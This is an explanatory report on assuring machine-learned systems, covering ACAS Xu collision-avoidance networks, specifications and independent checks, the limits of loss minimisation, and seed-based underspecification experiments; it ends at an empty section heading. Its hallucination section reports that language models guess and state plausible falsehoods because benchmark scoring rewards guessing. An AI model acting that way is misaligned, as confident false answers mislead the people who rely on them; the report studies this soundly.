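# Assuring learned systems whose specifications are not encoded in training

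## Learned systems, specifications and independent checks

A learned system has at least one part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Such parts find pedestrians in camera images, flag abnormalities in medical scans and translate text. The learned part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The function turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "pedestrian".

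People who depend on a learned system in a car or an aircraft want it to perform well on most inputs and to obey particular rules, some of them in every situation it can meet. Engineers have decades of practice in showing that hand-written software obeys rules, but much of that practice does not carry over to neural networks, because a network acquires its behaviour through training.

### Training and scoring a network

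In supervised learning, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists first among the main approaches, developers start from examples that pair an input with the right output. A training program runs the network on the examples and measures how far its outputs fall from the right ones. That measure is the loss, usually an average over all $n$ examples:

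$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct output for it, and $\ell$ is the size of the error on that example. The program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. A requirement that appears neither in the examples nor in $\ell$ does not directly influence the result.

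Developers test a trained network on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. The network's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right. High accuracy is good evidence that the network will do well on further examples from the same source, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on inputs from elsewhere.

### A network that advises an aircraft how to turn

The recurring example in this report is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

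The original design uses a large table of scores instead of a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty, solved the model by computer, and stored the resulting scores for each advisory in the table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a network to imitate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of 1000 (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). Their loss function penalizes differences from the table's scores, and it does so asymmetrically so that the network also keeps the advisories in the right order of preference.

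The most studied version uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes in a distance, two angles and two speeds and returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. These are research networks from an early prototype. Some systems in the ACAS X family were still under development and not public when *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) appeared, so the paper used open imitations. Findings about such networks are evidence about methods, and only indirectly about the equipment used on aircraft.

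In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten rules for the 45 networks. The fifth requires the advice "strong right" when another aircraft closes in from the left at short range. The exact rule applies only to the network for aircraft already at the same altitude with no turn previously advised. It covers cases where the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left of the nose, and flying within 0.005 radians of the opposite direction. The aircraft's own speed is 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder's is at most 400. For every combination of values in those ranges, "strong right" must have the lowest score.

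### Specification, verification, validation, assurance

The strong-right rule is a specification, which is a statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough to check. It serves a requirement, which is what people need, whether or not anyone has made it precise. Here the requirement is to stay clear of other aircraft.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that both the specification and the system meet the real need. NASA's *IV&V Overview* frames these as the questions of whether the developers are building the product right and whether they are building the right product.

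A network can break a rule and still be judged acceptable, as happened with another of the ten rules. Under this rule, the network must not rank "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories when an intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tested broke it. They report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. The people in charge may well have been right to decide that the rule was wrong, but a rule that is set aside whenever a network breaks it offers little protection.

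Assurance is a wider aim than verification or validation. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the report of the TIGARS project, treats it as justified confidence in the properties that matter, such as safety or reliability. Verification and validation both contribute to it, and so can operating experience or a separate device that catches bad outputs.

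### Averages and rules without exceptions

Accuracy is a claim about an average. If inputs and right answers come from some source $D$, accuracy estimates the probability

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_w(x) = y\big].$$

Most safety rules have another form. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification, defines safety as the property that something bad never happens: its definition has no room for "rarely". For a set of situations $X$ and a condition $\varphi$ on the output, the claim is

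$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad \varphi\big(x, f_w(x)\big) \text{ holds.}$$

One bad input makes this false, however unlikely that input is under $D$.

An average score can reveal little about such a claim, as the strong-right rule shows. The broadest of the ten rules covers all angles, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The strong-right rule occupies about six billionths of that volume. If test inputs were spread evenly over the whole volume, a network that gave the wrong advice everywhere in the rule's region but was right elsewhere would still score above 99.999999 per cent. A sample of 1.5 million such inputs would have less than a one in a hundred chance of including any from the region. These figures are only illustrative, because real encounters and test sets are not spread evenly and sensible testers pay particular attention to close approaches.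 But the earlier certification work on ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues object to it on the same grounds, that no finite number of encounters proves that a continuous function has no faults.

Even as averages, the usual accuracy scores are too low. The National Academies compare a leading image classifier's 97.0 per cent accuracy with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher, although it is a share of photographs rather than a failure rate for a whole system. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

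### From requirement to code

Makers of conventional critical software justify it by linking requirements to design, code and tests, rather than by relying on averages. In the traditional V-model, engineers work down one side of a V from requirements to design to code, then up the other through tests that check each level. This justification holds only if every link is recorded. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, requires project managers to maintain two-way traceability for the most critical classes of software, linking software requirements to higher-level requirements, system hazards, design, code and tests. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the civil aviation software standard DO-178C similarly requires every line of code to be justified by a requirement.

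Reading forwards, an engineer finds requirements that no code implements or no test covers; reading backwards, the engineer finds code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. NASA calls an element without a parent an "orphan" and asks the team to decide whether it is necessary. If it is, the team adds the missing requirement.

If a programmer had written the turn adviser by hand, a few lines of code would implement the strong-right rule by comparing distance and angle with fixed limits. A reviewer could read those lines, identify the hazard they address, and choose test encounters on either side of each limit. If someone later changed the limits, the trace from code to tests would show which tests to run again.

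### Where the chain breaks

Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 units, or roughly 13,000 weights. The program that multiplies inputs by weights is short, and engineers can trace and test it like any other, but it is the same for every network of that shape, good or bad. A network advises "strong right" because of the values of its weights, and no particular group of weights traces back to the strong-right rule. Engineers can therefore trace the rule only to the network as a whole, and they cannot trace backwards from the weights to identify behaviour that nobody asked for.

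Bloomfield and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions behind traditional formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish that software meets its requirements. It assumes that the way engineers design and build a system determines what it does, and that an analyst can work out what it does from the source code. Neither assumption holds for learned systems, because "their design determines how they learn, but not what they will learn". The TIGARS project takes this point from a 2003 NASA report by Schumann, Gupta and Nelson, so it predates modern networks.

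The National Academies say that the set of training examples takes the place of a written specification for each learned component. Developers should therefore specify how many examples there must be and along which dimensions they must vary. The committee also wants tests for spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data but nowhere else.

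This accurately describes practice, but a set of examples is a poor specification in the sense used here. It gives the right output for finitely many inputs and leaves the rest open, so it cannot state that something must never happen. Any error in the examples becomes part of the specification. The examples are adequate only if the training data vary in all the important ways in which new situations will differ, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this before deployment.

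The collision-avoidance networks are an easy case in one respect, because a complete non-learned system existed first. There was therefore a table to compare them with and enough understanding to write exact rules. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that this is unusual. A road vehicle's perception systems turn camera and laser readings into a picture of the surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues see no bounded specification for these systems and no obvious way to write one, because a rule about pedestrians would first need to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The 2026 workshop report still lists this as an open problem, and "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is one of its examples of a property that is hard even to define.

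### Meeting the intent and being safe

Even if the missing specification existed and the system met it, the system could still cause harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that people who build AI systems often wrongly treat a system that does what they intended as safe. In engineering, a system requirement expresses functions that satisfy someone's intent or needs, whereas safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, including through its intended functions. On this view, value alignment, the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, is one kind of system requirement, and meeting it does not establish safety.

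Khlaaf argues that risk assessment and outside oversight remain necessary however good the intent, because well-meant specifications leave hazards that nobody has explored. This answers the objection that a properly aligned system would be safe by definition, since "do no harm" is itself a human value. Khlaaf's argument seems right, if only for the practical reason that "do no harm" is too vague to check. Somebody has to work out how harm could arise before that value can become a specification.

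The strong-right rule shows how little a rule about a single answer can establish about a whole encounter. At the highest speeds the rule covers, the two aircraft close at 800 feet per second, so an intruder 400 feet away draws level in about half a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees in that time. The network can therefore give the advice the rule requires and barely change how close the aircraft pass, because that distance depends on the advice it gave earlier. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and concluded that the compression was unsafe.

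ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard that addresses harm of this sort. According to the National Academies, it covers systems that work as intended but encounter foreseeable misuse or situations beyond their abilities.

### What a check can be independent of

If a network's design does not determine what the network does, evidence about the design is not enough to assure it. Some assurance has to come from independent checks, whose results do not rely on the system's design, training data, tools or developers. Independence from each of these is a separate property.

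A check is independent of the design if its result doesn't depend on what the designers believed about why their network would work. Comparing the network's advice with the strong-right rule is such a check, because any network that gave the same outputs for the same inputs would get the same result.

A check is independent of the training data if its correct answers come from a different source. Held-out examples usually don't meet this condition. If the collision-avoidance table contained a wrong score, a network that copied the mistake would still score perfectly on test points from that table.

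Shared tools are easier to overlook. Bloomfield and colleagues ran a commercial bug-finding program on the source code of YOLO, an open-source system that recognises objects in images. Among other faults, they found many places where the code releases memory without checking that it may do so, which could cause it to load wrong but plausible weights. A tester who loads the network with the same code could be affected by the same fault.

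Finally, a check can be independent of the organisation that developed the system. The engineering body IEEE, whose definition NASA uses, divides this independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Roughly, the checkers form their own view of the product, choose what to examine, and have a budget that the developers do not control. NASA reports that problems on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers were involved, and that new tools and perspectives turn up problems in large systems like these.

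A check can be independent in one way but not in others. An outside laboratory that scores a network on the developer's held-out examples, using the developer's software, is independent of the developer but not of its data or tools.

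## What minimising a loss guarantees

A training program lowers the average loss over the examples it has. Developers care about a slightly different number, the average over everything the network will meet from the same source, which statisticians call the expected loss or risk:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average weighted by how often the source $D$ produces each input. A safety rule requires the condition $\varphi(x, f(x))$ to hold for every input $x$ in some region $A$, however rarely $D$ produces it.

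Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write such rules as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. In one of their examples, again from ACAS Xu, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Average and rule are not wholly unconnected. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R(f)$ is simply the error rate. The errors inside $A$ cannot outnumber the errors overall, so

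$$\Pr\big[f(x)\text{ is wrong} \mid x \in A\big] \;\le\; \frac{R(f)}{\Pr(A)}.$$

If a network has an error rate of 1 per cent and $A$ makes up a tenth of all inputs, the network must be right on at least 90 per cent of $A$. But if $A$ makes up less than a hundredth of all inputs, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the network could be wrong on every input in $A$.

### What a held-out test can establish

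In the standard workflow described in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), developers split their data at random, choose a type of network, minimise the average loss on one part of the data, and use the other part to refine their choices by trial and error. After that refinement, the second part can no longer give a sound estimate of $R$, because the developers have picked the network that happened to do well on it. A sound estimate needs further examples that played no role in any choice.

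Given such examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the test can be. If the network gets a fraction $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent examples wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples,

$$R(f) \;\le\; \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If a network gets 3 per cent of the test wrong, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is at most 4.2 per cent. The bound works because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel, and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A test with no errors supports a tighter limit. A network with error rate $R$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability $(1-R)^n$, which drops below 5 per cent once $R$ exceeds about $3/n$. If a network gets all 10,000 examples right, we can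 therefore be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

This guarantee is better than it may look because it is independent of the design, in the sense of the previous section. Neither formula contains the number of weights, the training method or anything else about how the developers built the network.

The conditions are easy to violate, though. If the developers try twenty networks on the same test and keep the best, the margin has to cover all twenty and grows to 1.7 points. If the examples are frames from the same few videos, 10,000 of them may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. If the network is used at a hospital with a different scanner, $D$ has changed and the bound no longer applies. Even when every condition holds, the bound limits only the total amount of error, so the errors could all fall in the one region where a rule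 matters.

### One input in a million

Suppose that $A$ contains one in every million inputs and that a network breaks its rule on all of them. The network's accuracy is at most 0.0001 percentage points lower than that of an otherwise identical network that follows the rule, so nobody choosing between the two by their test scores would see a difference.

A test of $n$ independent examples includes no input from $A$ with probability $(1-10^{-6})^n$. A test of 10,000 examples therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of including any input from $A$, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3 million examples. Even if the test includes such an input, testers could still overlook a violation of the rule. A network with 97 per cent accuracy makes about 300 errors on 10,000 examples, and a violation would be counted as just another error unless the testers also compared each output with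 the rule.

The training data may have the same gap. A million training examples have a 37 per cent chance of including none from $A$, and then the training loss provides no direct information about the right behaviour there.

A deployed system soon encounters inputs in $A$. If it makes ten decisions a second on independent inputs, it processes a million inputs in 100,000 seconds, so it would encounter $A$ about every 28 hours. A fleet of a thousand such systems would encounter it about every 100 seconds. Real inputs are not independent, because a camera that records an unusual scene records it in many successive frames. The long-run share of violations stays the same, but they come in bursts with longer gaps between them. Bursts can be worse than isolated violations, because averaging over several frames doesn't remove a mistake that occurs in all of them.

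One in a million is a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Developers seldom know the probability of the regions their rules cover, and some regions, such as encounters with a new type of aircraft, have zero probability under the training source.

### The argument and its premises

The case that training does not secure unwritten rules rests on three premises:

1. Training selects a network for its average loss on examples.
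2. A network that breaks a rule only in a rare or absent region can have practically the same average loss as one that keeps it.
3. Nothing else about training reliably selects the network that keeps the rule.

If all three are true, a low loss is no guarantee that a network keeps the rule.

Training selects for low average loss almost by definition. The workflow that Teney and colleagues describe uses an average twice, first when the program adjusts the weights and again when developers choose between finished networks.

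The premise about equal losses is partly arithmetic, and the one-in-a-million example establishes that part for errors that count as 0 or 1. Some losses penalise confident mistakes more heavily. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. But even if a network gave the right answer a probability of one in ten billion, its loss on that example would be only about 23, and one such example in a million would add 0.000023 to the average. The premise fails when $A$ is common, because frequent violations there would noticeably raise the average loss.

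The other part is the claim that some of the networks that training could return fit the examples and still break the rule. Teney and colleagues think there are usually many such networks. They define the degree of underspecification as the share of an architecture's possible networks that have low loss on both training and validation data but disagree on inputs from elsewhere. In their example, photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities. A network can label these correctly using either the animal or the background, and the data give no reason to prefer one to the other until they include a bird in a street. Training experiments have since produced equally accurate networks that differ in this way.

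#### A preference for simple functions

The premise that nothing else selects the rule-keeping network is the most doubtful of the three. Something besides the loss influences the result, since the loss alone cannot explain why networks do well on new examples. Researchers call these influences inductive biases, meaning the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which network it returns out of the many that fit the data. A common view is that training is biased towards simple functions. If so, a turn adviser that has learned good advice for encounters on all sides of $A$ will tend to continue the same pattern across $A$. The rule will then hold even though training did not require it, which probably happens often.

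But simplicity helps only with rules that continue the surrounding pattern, and many safety rules are exceptions to a pattern. A car may enter a junction on a green light, except when an ambulance is crossing. The simplest function that fits the common cases omits this exception. The right bias also depends on the task. Favouring shape over texture is right for birds in street scenes, but Teney and colleagues point out that the opposite makes sense for segmenting medical images. The objection therefore gives a reason to expect many networks to follow many rules, but we would still have to check which network follows which rule.

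#### Perfect accuracy

A network that gave the right answer on every input would keep every rule that the right answers keep, which is why higher accuracy is worth having for safety as well as for performance. But a measured score does not show that the network is right on every input. A test of $n$ examples with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of about $3/n$. Even an expected loss of exactly zero would not constrain the network's outputs on inputs that $D$ never produces.

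Cordeiro and colleagues make this last point about robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input cause at most a small change in the output. They conclude that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the requirement covers inputs that are in no data set.

Cordeiro and colleagues partly support the view that inputs which never occur do not matter. They hold that a specification should cover only the inputs a network could meet in normal operation. For photographs, however, nobody has precisely defined that set, and the usual substitute is a small region around each training example. An attacker or a faulty sensor can also supply inputs that normal operation would not. So perfect accuracy does imply what the objection says, but developers can establish it only where the inputs are few enough to check one by one, and such a check verifies the network rather than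 being a result of minimising the loss.

#### Changing the loss

Developers can also write the rule into training. They can draw extra examples from $A$, which makes the region common in the data, or add a penalty for violations:

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) = L(w) + \lambda\, V(w)$$

Here $V(w)$ measures how badly the network breaks the rule on inputs sampled from $A$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The argument does not apply to such a network in the same way, because the loss now includes the rule. But the rule is no longer unwritten, because someone had to write a specification that states it and identifies the region.

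The penalty is also an average over sampled points of $A$, so it can miss a small part of $A$ just as the original loss missed $A$. Adversarial training goes further by searching near each example for the input that most increases the loss and training on that, but the search can miss the worst case. Cordeiro and colleagues describe methods that turn properties written in a fragment of formal logic into training objectives. They also report discrepancies between the training objective and the property that a verifier later checks, even for simple robustness. Experiments are needed to measure how much a changed loss improves compliance, and the improvement may be large, but changing the loss does not guarantee compliance.

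So a low loss does not guarantee that a network will follow a rule that was not encoded in its training, though this does not mean the network will break the rule.

### Truthfulness

In the collision-avoidance example, the loss is almost the same whether the system keeps the rule or breaks it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is worse for truthfulness, because ordinary training and scoring favour guessing. The paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, such as an invented birthday.

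A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a program adjusts the network to give high probability to a very large body of text by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The result is called a base model. This loss does not measure whether text is true, and Kalai and colleagues show why a base model will generally produce some false statements even if all its training text is true.

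They divide plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then imagine a quiz in which half the items are real text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this quiz by answering "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of items it gets wrong and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it generates an error when it writes freely, then

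$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

In this formula, $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often generated text lies above the threshold and how often real text does.

The proof splits twice the quiz error into two parts, the share of real text below the threshold and the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors above it is no greater than the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of real text below the threshold is within $\delta$ of the probability that the model generates text below it. Valid texts account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and errors account for the rest.

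For birthdays the subtracted terms are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also keeps $\delta$ low, because if the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling would reduce the loss, and training would tend to make that correction. A base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state false ones.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate a minimum error rate for facts without any pattern, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of once-seen items in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The minimum is approximate because the theorem subtracts a margin, which by the paper's formula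 shrinks from about 12 percentage points for a million training examples to half a point for a billion.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The result does not make hallucination inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues themselves point out. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never errs, but it would be badly miscalibrated as a model of text. A base model that matched the training distribution exactly would not err either, which is the objection from perfect accuracy again, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

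Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of error-free text is generous. Real training text contains falsehoods, and a model that imitated it perfectly would repeat them. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory had no separate notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in that framework is whatever the source of documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Both theories connect to truth in the ordinary sense only by assuming that the source is truthful.

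#### Scoring that favours guessing

After pretraining, developers refine a model further, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this aim. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better however small $q$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

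Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. The proposal amounts to changing the score so that it includes the requirement.

The arithmetic is correct and shows what a perfect test-taker would do. Kalai and colleagues also claim that today's models guess because developers tune them for such tests. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with a survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment.

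### How often current models guess

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions that models answer without tools. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

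Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it gets about 12 per cent of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gets about 48 per cent right and only 2 per cent wrong. Someone who has to take each answer on trust may prefer Argon, while someone who can check the answers gets more right ones from Fable.

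The choice of score changes the ranking much as Kalai and colleagues would predict. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the two most accurate models were GPT-5 and Grok 4, both at 39 per cent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra beat Argon on accuracy by 63 per cent to 50, but the two were almost level, at 43 and 42, when the score deducted points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' overall index now gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 per cent.

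The figures are fairly good evidence that pretraining alone does not determine how often a finished model guesses. Large language models all go through the kind of pretraining that Kalai and colleagues analyse, yet their rates differ by more than fifty percentage points. A model can also guess less without giving fewer right answers. The rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. Of Google's two models, Carbon is ten points more accurate than Argon and also guesses more.

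The figures do not show what causes the differences, because Artificial Analysis tests finished models from the outside, and these models differ simultaneously in their data, later training and effort settings. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, although a model may confidently repeat a falsehood it learned from its training text. Each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed, about a fifth of the test for Claude Fable 5.2 and about half for Argon.

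The rate also depends on the choice of questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones. Argon's rate fell from 15 to 4 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51 to 50. To find out whether scoring causes guessing, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, and test both on the same questions.

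## Training experiments with and without a written requirement

Researchers can isolate the effect of one part of training by training the same network repeatedly and changing only that part. In some experiments they change only the random seed, which shows how much of the network's behaviour ordinary training does not determine. In others they add a requirement to the loss and measure how well the trained network satisfies it.

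### Changing only the random seed

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the examples. The computer generates these numbers from a single number, the seed, so training with a different seed produces a different network from the same data and code. Developers usually pick seeds arbitrarily.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested for underspecification, where equally accurate networks behave differently on inputs from other sources. They trained sets of networks that differed only in the random seed and confirmed that they scored almost the same on held-out examples. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. A subgroup test scores a network separately on parts of the held-out data, such as patients with different skin types.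 A shifted test uses distorted examples or examples from another source. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as replacing "man" with "woman", and checks for changes in the output that the detail does not justify.

Evidence of underspecification is a difference in stress-test scores between networks that looked the same before the test. A low average score is not enough, because the inputs may be harder. D'Amour and colleagues therefore asked whether the spread in stress-test scores was large compared with the spread on held-out examples, whether held-out accuracy predicted the stress-test scores, and whether the spread exceeded the noise of a small test.

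Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. Of $N$ people, $S$ can still catch the disease and $I$ are infected, and the number infected changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\, I\, \frac{S}{N} - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 1.25$ and $D = 1$ initially grows at the same rate as one with $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 10$, but the model predicts that about 2 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 36 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the arbitrary starting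 value of $D$ determined the forecast.

#### Photographs

In a full-sized case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of the 50 probably differed by about ten points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

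Behaviour on brightened photographs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Ordinary training can therefore produce consistent behaviour that the loss does not specify.

Copies with nearly the same average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, but two copies gave different answers on 51 per cent of the images. On ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, they differed on about 25 per cent. The 51 per cent is less alarming than it seems because the copies were right on only 26 per cent of ObjectNet images, and some disagreements may be between two wrong answers.

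#### Eyes and skin

The medical case most relevant to deployment is a network for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues took one network pretrained on other images and fine-tuned (trained further) ten versions of it on retinal photographs from four types of camera. The versions differed only in their random starting values. The stress test used photographs from a fifth type of camera.

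The versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some of this was expected, because scores are noisier on small tests and the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. But the spread was still larger in a statistical comparison that allowed for the sample sizes (p = 0.007). Two of the versions also gave well-matched probabilities of disease on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability could therefore refer different patients depending on an arbitrary choice of seed.

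The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 images, chance alone would produce a spread this large about 3 per cent of the time. The test covered four skin types, so one such result is not very surprising. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

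#### Pronouns

Their language experiment used a version of the language model BERT with 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks had a test accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The contrastive test used sentences in which grammar and context settle the answer, and measured the correlation between a network's choices and the share of women in the occupation mentioned. This ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Test accuracy was almost useless for telling which networks relied most on gender stereotypes.

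A seed experiment can miss underspecification, because different seeds may happen to lead to similar networks. Teney and colleagues trained networks to differ by adding a penalty when two of them responded to the same small changes in an input. Three networks trained this way to answer questions about pictures agreed on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture. Similar results across seeds are therefore weak evidence that training determines whether a network meets a requirement.

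### When the data favour the wrong cue

A network can also fail because the training data favour the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network, studied by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied strongly on surgical ink when diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink in a photograph was good evidence of cancer. The ink may even have added information to the photograph, because the doctors could have known things about the patient that the camera didn't record. If so, a network that used the ink would score better on held-out photographs than one that ignored it. In use, the network is supposed to help judge whether a lesion is cancerous before a doctor marks it, so the ink would usually be missing.

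Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the answer in the data but is not the one people intend the network to use. When the shortcut improves accuracy on the data, as the ink probably did, retraining with a new seed does not help, because every accurate network will tend to use it. More photographs from the same clinics would only strengthen the pattern. Developers have to change the data, for example by photographing lesions before anyone marks them or by combining photographs from clinics with different marking habits.

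Underspecification needs a different remedy. The pronoun networks did not have to use the stereotype to be accurate, and some used it much less than others, so a developer could keep one of the better networks, given a test to identify it. Retraining a few times helps distinguish underspecification from a problem with the data. If all the networks fail a stress test in the same way, the data are the likelier cause. If only some fail, the training procedure does not determine whether a network passes.

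Copies of one network trained with different seeds may each pick up a different shortcut. Letting several networks vote reduces the effect of these chance differences, but it doesn't correct errors that every network learns from the data. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that voting groups disagreed with each other much less than single networks did. On X-rays, though, the groups kept making some of the same mistakes, which suggests that their members had learned the same misleading patterns.

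### Larger and pretrained networks

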